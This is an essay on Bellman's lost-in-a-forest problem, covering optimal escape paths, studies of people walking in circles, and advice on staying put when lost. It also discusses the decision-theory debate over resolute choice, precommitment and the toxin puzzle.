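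The other forest has one straight edge, at a known distance but in an unknown direction. Half the directions the hiker might choose never reach it. If the edge is 1 km away, he could walk 1 km and then follow a full circle around his starting point, which would take at most 7.28 km. John Isbell described a better route in 1957. The hiker walks about 1.15 km, cuts back to the circle, follows it for 210 degrees, and leaves it in a straight line for the last kilometre. The total is about 6.4 km, the shortest possible worst case. Georgiou has since solved the average case in *Optimal Average Disk-Inspection via Fermat's Principle*.

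Knowing the distance to the edge can make a curved route better than a straight one, even in a round forest. Suppose the hiker in the 5 km forest knows that the nearest edge is 1 km away, but not in which direction. Walking straight could take him 9 km, while a curved search described by Finch and Wetzel would take at most about 6.2 km. *Optimal online escape path against a certificate* (Langetepe and Kübel, 2016) presents a path for hikers who know how far away the boundary is. In discs, strips and the other convex forests for which mathematicians then knew the best fixed path, this path always gets the hiker out earlier than the fixed one.

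These results don't refute Descartes, because his travellers did not know the shape of their forest or the distance to its edge, and a straight line does eventually lead out of any real forest. But the results do show that keeping to a *plan* is different from keeping to a *direction*. Zalgaller's hiker turns several times, at points he fixed before setting out. If he lost patience halfway and began the route again from where he stood, he would no longer be guaranteed to get out within 2.278 widths. Until he reaches the edge, he learns only that he is still in the forest, which he had already allowed for in his plan.

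### Which forests have mathematicians solved?

Exact solutions are still rare. A straight line gives the shortest worst-case walk out of what mathematicians call "fat" forests, which include squares and all regular polygons with more sides. Finch and Wetzel report that a straight line is also best for rectangles up to about 2.05 times as long as they are wide, and that Zalgaller's path is best beyond that ratio. In a forest 1 km wide and 10 km long, a straight walk could take just over 10 km, whereas Zalgaller's path always leads out within 2.28 km.

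The equilateral triangle took longer to solve. In 1965 Abram Besicovitch found a three-segment zigzag about 0.982 times as long as one side, which makes it slightly better than a straight line. Coulton and Movshovich (2006), in *Besicovitch triangles cover unit arcs*, proved his conjecture that no shorter path works. Mathematicians later extended the result to isosceles triangles with base angles between 45 and 60 degrees.

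In July 2026, Temerev and Doria solved the problem for a flatter triangle, with angles of 36, 36 and 108 degrees, in *The exact solution of Bellman's lost-in-a-forest problem for the golden gnomon*. If the triangle's equal sides are 1 km long, the best path has seven pieces and is about 1.283 km long, while a straight line could take 1.618 km. They used AI models to search for the path and draft the proof, and checked the proof's longest algebraic parts with the proof checker Lean.

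The problem remains unsolved for most thin forests and those with inward bends, according to Canel; approximate answers are easier to get. Deng (2026), in *Proof and More Variations of Bellman's Lost-in-a-forest Problem*, replaces the hiker's unknown position and heading with a finite list of possibilities, then uses a computer to find the shortest route that would reach the edge in all of them. As the possibilities become more closely spaced, the length of the route approaches the true optimum.

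### People who try to walk straight

All these results assume that the hiker can follow the path he has chosen. In *Walking straight into circles* (2009), Souman, Frissen and colleagues tested whether people can do this, using GPS to record walks of several hours in a large forest and in the Sahara.

Six students tried to walk straight for about four hours through a dense, flat forest in Germany. Science News' *How to walk in circles without really trying* reports that the four who walked under an overcast sky all went in circles, and three of them repeatedly crossed their own paths without noticing. The two who walked in sunshine kept an almost perfectly straight course, except for short periods when clouds covered the sun.

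In the Tunisian Sahara, two men walked by day with the sun in view. They veered somewhat but did not circle. A third walked at night and kept his direction while he could see the full moon. After clouds hid it, he made several sharp turns and ended up heading back the way he had come.

Only nine people took part, and the researchers could not control the weather. The most convincing evidence comes from changes within single walks, because the same person walked straight when the sun or moon was visible and strayed when it was not.

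The researchers also blindfolded 15 students and asked them to walk straight across a large field. Some walked in circles less than 20 metres across. Yong (2009) reports in *Do lost people really go round in circles?* that after 50 minutes most were still within about 100 metres of where they started, although at an ordinary pace they could have covered more than 3 km. When the students were allowed to lift the blindfold for one minute in every five or ten, they set off straight again each time.

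Souman and colleagues concluded that people walk in such circles because small random errors in the body's sense of direction add up until what feels like straight ahead no longer is. Their results did not support the popular explanation that one leg is longer or stronger than the other. Only three of the 15 walkers consistently veered to one side, and shoes with soles of different thickness made no difference.

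Later studies have repeated the blindfold trials rather than the long forest walks. Bestaven, Guillaud and Cazalets (2012), in *Is "Circling" Behavior in Humans Related to Postural Asymmetry?*, had 15 people wearing blindfolds and earmuffs walk in a large exhibition hall. Only 11 per cent of their 88 walks were straight, and on average people began to veer after about 10 metres. Leg length again made no difference. But the side to which people veered was related to how they distributed their weight when standing, so the errors may not be entirely random. Practice in navigation does not seem to help. *Effect of orienteering experience on walking and running* found that trained orienteers kept their direction no better than track athletes when they could not see or hear.

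A traveller can therefore follow Descartes's advice resolutely and still wander. If he lost his heading entirely every 100 metres, the square law implies that he would walk about 250 km, on average, to get from the centre of the 5 km forest to its edge. This model is crude, since people drift gradually, but it shows that resolve helps little without something external to steer by. In the Max Planck Society's *Walking in circles* (2009), Marc Ernst, one of the researchers, recommended using a distant tower or mountain, or the sun. In thick forest under cloud, a compass would also work. To keep a straight line, a traveller has to keep checking his surroundings, which also gives him a chance to notice a village.

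### Staying put

Descartes thought that staying in one place was worse than wandering. Search-and-rescue teams now generally tell lost walkers to stay where they are, unless the place is dangerous. The advice makes sense because someone is coming to look for them.

A person who walks straight at 4 km an hour could be anywhere within 4 km of the starting point after one hour, an area of about 50 square kilometres. After three hours the area is about 450 square kilometres. Because the area grows with the square of the distance, walking steadily helps a traveller reach the edge of the forest but makes him much harder for searchers to find. He may also walk into ground they have already covered. If he stays put, the area they have to search stops growing.

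Whether a lost hiker should wait or walk depends largely on whether anyone will miss him and know roughly where to look. A hiker who told a friend his route should usually wait. Someone nobody expects home, with little food and no way to call for help, is in much the same position as Descartes's travellers and may do better to walk, if he has some way to keep his direction. Waiting takes persistence too, since a hiker who sits still for two hours and then sets off has used up daylight and left the place where searchers might have found him.

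## Resolute choice and its critics, from the 1950s to today

The travellers so far have wanted only to get out of the forest, and have been unsure only which way to go. A traveller may also change his mind about what he wants. Suppose he sets out one morning meaning to leave the forest that day. He knows that his route passes a pleasant clearing and that, once there, he will prefer to stop for the night. In the morning he assigns a value of 10 to getting out that day and a value of 4 to stopping in the clearing.

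Decision theorists distinguish three ways of handling such a plan. In naive choice, he adopts the plan that looks best now and ignores the change he could foresee. He walks to the clearing, stops, and gets 4. In sophisticated choice, he considers only plans that he predicts he will want to carry out. He can see that he would stop at the clearing on his own, so if a guide will force him onwards for a fee of 2, he hires the guide and gets 8. In resolute choice, he would rather stop when he reaches the clearing, but he goes on because that was his plan, and gets 10.

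If the sophisticated walker cannot hire a guide, he might take a longer path around the clearing, worth perhaps 6. If there is no such path, he will stop in the clearing, worth 4, as the naive walker does, but he will have expected to stop and prepared for it.

### From Strotz to McClennen

The problem goes back to *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), in which the American economist Robert Strotz imagined someone who plans how to spread a fixed stock of goods over time and can revise the plan later, without having learned anything new. He showed that such a person will keep to the plan only if they discount future satisfactions at a constant rate, so that each day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. Two future rewards then keep their ranking as they come nearer. Strotz supposed that most of us are born giving extra weight to whatever is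 close, which leads to the reversals that Elster later described.

Strotz used the term "spendthrifts" for people who never learn to deal with this inconsistency. People who recognise it can precommit or look for the best plan among those they will actually follow. Bermúdez, in *Self-Control, Decision Theory, and Rationality*, traces the term "sophisticated" to Peter Hammond in 1976 and applies it to precommitment as well.

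Strotz also considered the option of obeying an old plan just because it had once been best, and rejected it as irrational. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the philosopher Edward McClennen defended a version of that option, which he called resolute choice.

Strotz took his epigraph from Ulysses's orders to his crew, and the usual examples in the later debate are cigarettes, savings and television. Applying these theories to Descartes's travellers is therefore a reconstruction and should not be attributed to the theorists.

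### Which ranking counts?

The scores of 4, 8 and 10 all come from the morning's ranking. At the clearing the walker ranks his options differently, say with stopping at 7 and going on at 5. By these figures the naive walker has done best. The morning's scores give him a reason, in the morning, to hope that he will be resolute, but they do not show that going on is rational once he is in the clearing and wants to stop.

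Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* presents the difficulty as a dilemma. Commitment seems redundant if we prefer the option we have committed to, and irrational if we do not.

The resolute walker has one clear advantage over the walker with the guide. Both get out of the forest today, but only the walker with the guide has paid. A walker would rather go on without paying than pay and go on, both in the morning and at the clearing. Andreou therefore suggests that precommitment may be needlessly roundabout for people who are capable of resolve. At the clearing, however, the walker has to choose between going on and stopping, no longer between going on with or without a guide.

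### McClennen and Gauthier on how to deliberate

McClennen argued against an assumption that decision theorists call separability. Under separability, a rational chooser considers only the outcomes still open and how he values them now, so an earlier plan matters only if it has changed those outcomes or how he values them. A resolute chooser violates separability and, as Bermúdez explains, does not maximise expected utility.

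McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier replied that we should assess ways of deliberating before we assess single acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), they held that a rational person follows the deliberative procedure that best serves their concerns, even when it calls for an act that serves those concerns less well than another would. People who always choose the best act of the moment have to hire guides. McClennen regarded weakness of will as a "sign of imperfect rationality", a phrase that *McClennen on Resolute Choice* quotes. On his view, reason requires the walker to go on, so the walker who does so is not overpowering his reason by force of will.

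Gauthier's argument began with an example from David Hume. Two farmers have crops that ripen at different times, and each would gain from the other's help. But once the farmer with the early crop has been helped with his harvest, he has nothing to gain by returning the favour. His neighbour foresees this and refuses to help, so each harvests alone. Both would do better if the farmer with the early crop could sincerely promise to help in return and would keep his word. Gauthier proposed that such a farmer should keep an assurance unless keeping it would leave him worse off than if he had never given it.

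The walker's resolution passes the same test. Without it, he would have hired the guide, and at the clearing he would value his prospects at 3, the 5 from going on minus the guide's fee of 2. He gets 5 if he keeps the resolution.

Thoma (2017), in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, objects that temptation differs from the farmers' case. The farmers want the same things throughout, so there is a fixed standard for judging procedures. The walker's wants have changed, and if rationality means serving one's preferences, the standard has changed with them. By the walker's preferences in the clearing, the best procedure for the whole day was to walk there without paying anyone and then stop, which is worth 7. Gauthier's test compares 5 with 3 and leaves out the 7. By 1997 Gauthier also had doubts about extending his argument to temptation, though for a different reason.

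### The toxin puzzle

In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka described a case in which preferences stay the same. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. The money will arrive hours before the person is due to drink, and they can keep it without drinking. They may not use hypnotists or side bets.

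By the afternoon there is nothing to gain from drinking. Anyone who foresees this will expect not to drink, which makes it hard to intend to drink. Gauthier and McClennen conclude that someone who did well to adopt the plan is rationally required to drink. Thoma's point about shifting standards does not apply here, since the person always prefers having both the million and the illness to having neither. But the person would most like to have the million without the illness, and in the afternoon can get that by not drinking.

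Many philosophers find this conclusion so implausible that they count it against the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, revised in May 2025, reports wide agreement that we should resist temptations that each bring a small gain but together lead to disaster. It reports no such agreement about drinking the toxin.

In lecture notes called *Strength of Will* (2009), the philosopher Richard Holton was more sympathetic. He asked how we would bring up children in a world full of such offers, and pointed out that we already teach them to treat a promise as settling the matter. The comparison is imperfect because breaking a promise lets down someone who relied on it, while nobody relies on the toxin drinker. Andreou's *Morality and Diachronic Choice* (2025) explores how moral choice over time, rational choice over time and problems of collective action are connected.

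The walker can be resolute even if the puzzle remains unsolved, because he benefits from walking out of the forest, whereas the billionaire pays for an intention and does not care whether it is carried out.

### Bratman and Holton on reconsideration

Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, started from the reasons people have for planning. We have little time and limited powers of reasoning, so we settle some questions in advance and let the answers guide later decisions. Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, illustrates this with a decision to attend a conference. That decision leaves open what to wear, raises the question of how to travel, and rules out a faculty meeting on the same day. A plan can be useful in this way only if the planner does not keep reconsidering it, although new information may be a good reason to reconsider it.

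Bratman holds that there is rational pressure to stick to a plan as long as nothing is wrong with it. He also thinks planners should consider how they will see their choice at the end, and generally avoid changes they will regret. If the walker will wish tomorrow that he had gone on, that is a reason to go on today. Someone who doesn't drink the toxin has both the money and their health, so they have little to regret. In work from 2014 and 2018, Bratman moved away from the idea that resolute people act against their present preferences, and suggested that they may instead be under rational pressure to change those preferences.

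Holton focuses on resolutions, which *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (2003) defines as intentions formed partly to defeat contrary desires that a person fears they may come to have. Temptation often alters judgement as well as desire, so the walker in the clearing may sincerely come to think that stopping is better. In Holton's view, the walker is irrational if he reconsiders, decides that he ought to stop, and walks on anyway. But he may rationally decline to reconsider, even if reconsidering would have changed his mind. Holton's *Rational Resolve* (2004) describes such a person's change of belief as merely potential.

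One of Holton's examples does not involve temptation. The commander of a ship knows only that an attack is coming from somewhere within a 30-degree arc. With time to calculate, he could locate the attacker and fire a single missile. But he expects further attacks, so he decides to fire a barrage across the whole arc when the moment comes and to attend to other things until then. If he reconsidered, he would do the calculation and change his plan, but he has good reason not to reconsider.

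This defence depends on a difference between reconsidering and merely having a doubt. Holton thinks there is one, provided that reconsidering is a complex process. Others doubt that people can keep a question closed in this way. Bruxvoort (2023), in *Resolution and Resolve*, argues that a further intention not to reconsider will be too weak, because temptation makes the reasons for giving in vivid.

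Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control*, objects that self-control has to work while people are paying full attention to the temptation. He proposes that people discount a delayed reward by dividing its value by 1 + *kD*, where *D* is the delay and *k* measures impatience. If *k* is 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 1 at a delay of ten units. Further rewards of 10 after 20, 30 and 40 units are worth about 0.53, 0.36 and 0.27, for a total of 2.15. At a constant discount rate that also made the first reward worth 1, the total would be only 1.11. Someone who treats today's choice as a precedent for many others therefore has more at stake and may prefer to hold out. Ainslie cites a 2001 experiment in which Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello had students choose between smaller, earlier sums of money and larger, later ones. More students chose the larger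 sums when they made five such choices at once. Treating a choice as a precedent might help a walker who passes a clearing every day, but it is less help to someone who is lost only once.

Holton also believes that keeping a resolution takes effort and uses up willpower, much as physical resistance uses up muscular energy, according to a review of *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A well-known experiment seemed to support this idea, since students who had resisted fresh cookies gave up sooner on a puzzle. Bermúdez notes that a later replication project across many laboratories found little evidence of the effect. That is a problem for the comparison with muscles, but Holton's advice about when to reconsider does not depend on that comparison.

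### Does a decision create a reason?

Descartes's forest passage left open whether the travellers' decision is itself a reason to go on. Most philosophers who have written on resolutions, including Bratman and Holton, deny that a resolution creates a reason to carry it out. The worry is that people could otherwise make any foolish act more reasonable by resolving to do it. Travellers who decided on a whim to wade into a bog, for example, would then have a reason to wade in. Bales and Handfield (2021) report that this denial is a near-consensus and argue against it.

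Some philosophers avoid the difficulty by treating intentions as a kind of desire. In *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, Mintoff explains Robert Audi's account, on which someone who intends to mow a neighbour's lawn has come to want to do so more than anything else, and so has an ordinary reason to do it. Mintoff doubts that intentions reduce to desires and beliefs. Even if they do, the account would not help the walker in the clearing, who still intends to leave but now has a stronger desire to stay.

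A person may have good reason to decide early even if deciding gives them no further reason to act. Verbeek illustrates this with a modern Ulysses who will pass a bar on his way home to dinner. His friends are drinking there, and he expects to prefer the bar when they call to him. He decides beforehand because he distrusts the judgement he will make at the door.

### Three travellers

If the traveller who has walked 3 km from the centre of the 5 km forest now feels uneasy but has learned nothing new, going straight on is still his shortest way out, so he doesn't need a theory of resolute choice to justify walking on.

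Another traveller hears noises from one side and then the other, and each time he feels fairly sure that he has found a road. Suppose only one such noise in ten comes from a road. That is far below the 46 per cent chance that would justify turning towards a possible road 1 km to the side, and following the noise would lengthen his walk by about 0.66 km on average. A perfectly calm reasoner would remember these odds and ignore the noise. Someone who cannot do this while walking would do better to decide in advance what he will stop for, such as smoke or a visible track, and to review his direction only at set times.

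This traveller faces a further problem if he cannot rank the directions. Turning east after an hour is worse than having gone east at the start, but it may still be neither better nor worse than continuing north. He could turn, and later turn again, without ever choosing an option he ranked below another, and still end up worse off than if he had kept to either direction. The philosopher John Broome found this pattern in the story of Abraham, who might set out to sacrifice Isaac and then turn back at the foot of the mountain, having damaged his son's trust for nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Bratman's pressure to keep to a plan as a remedy. This pressure would favour going on where the traveller's preferences do not settle whether to go on or turn.

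Only the traveller in the clearing needs resolute choice in the strict sense, because only he has to act against what he now prefers. Thoma suggests that a person's preferences may misrepresent what really matters to them. If the traveller still cares most about getting home and the clearing has merely distracted him, then going on is an ordinary means to that end. If his aims have changed, we need a reason why the morning's aims should outrank the afternoon's. Strotz had raised a similar question about whose wishes count. He compared a person over time to an infinity of individuals and found no easy answer.

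Verbeek's appeal to distrust justifies resolve in only some cases. A traveller who knows that tired legs make him short-sighted has reason to trust his morning judgement more. Verbeek contrasts this with Mark, an 11-year-old who finds girls repulsive but foresees that he will soon like them. Mark has no reason to resolve now to avoid them, because he can expect his values to change without his judgement getting worse. Resolute choice in the strict sense is therefore hardest to defend when a traveller judges soundly in the clearing but has come to want something new, which is also the case where no alternative would work.

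### Firmness and stubbornness

Holton defines weakness of will as the *unreasonable* revision of a resolution, and strength of will as reasonable persistence in one. He imagines resolving to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like. If the thirst after one day is far worse than expected, carrying on would be mere stubbornness. The definition depends heavily on what counts as "reasonable", as Descartes's account did on what counts as "feeble", but it at least directs attention to what the resolution was for. A traveller who expected to be tired and resolved to walk on anyway has already allowed for tiredness, but not for a broken ankle.

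Firmness does not require a fixed timetable either. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman (2012), whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, describe someone who breaks off from an important memo to browse the web. No single extra second of browsing will keep the memo from being finished, but enough of them together will, so the writer must stop in time, though not necessarily at a moment chosen in advance. Similarly, the traveller may rest in the clearing longer than he planned, provided he leaves early enough to get out of the forest before dark.

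The hardest cases are those in which the traveller mistakes his wish to stop for evidence that he should. When tired, he may become convinced that the village lies behind him. Holton does not count it as weakness of will to drop a resolution because one now thinks it rested on a mistake, even if the new belief is unreasonable. He makes an exception when the belief is a rationalisation caused by the desires the resolution was meant to defeat. The traveller may be unable to tell whether his belief is a rationalisation, but he can at least ask himself whether the same signs would have convinced him in the morning, before his legs began to ache.
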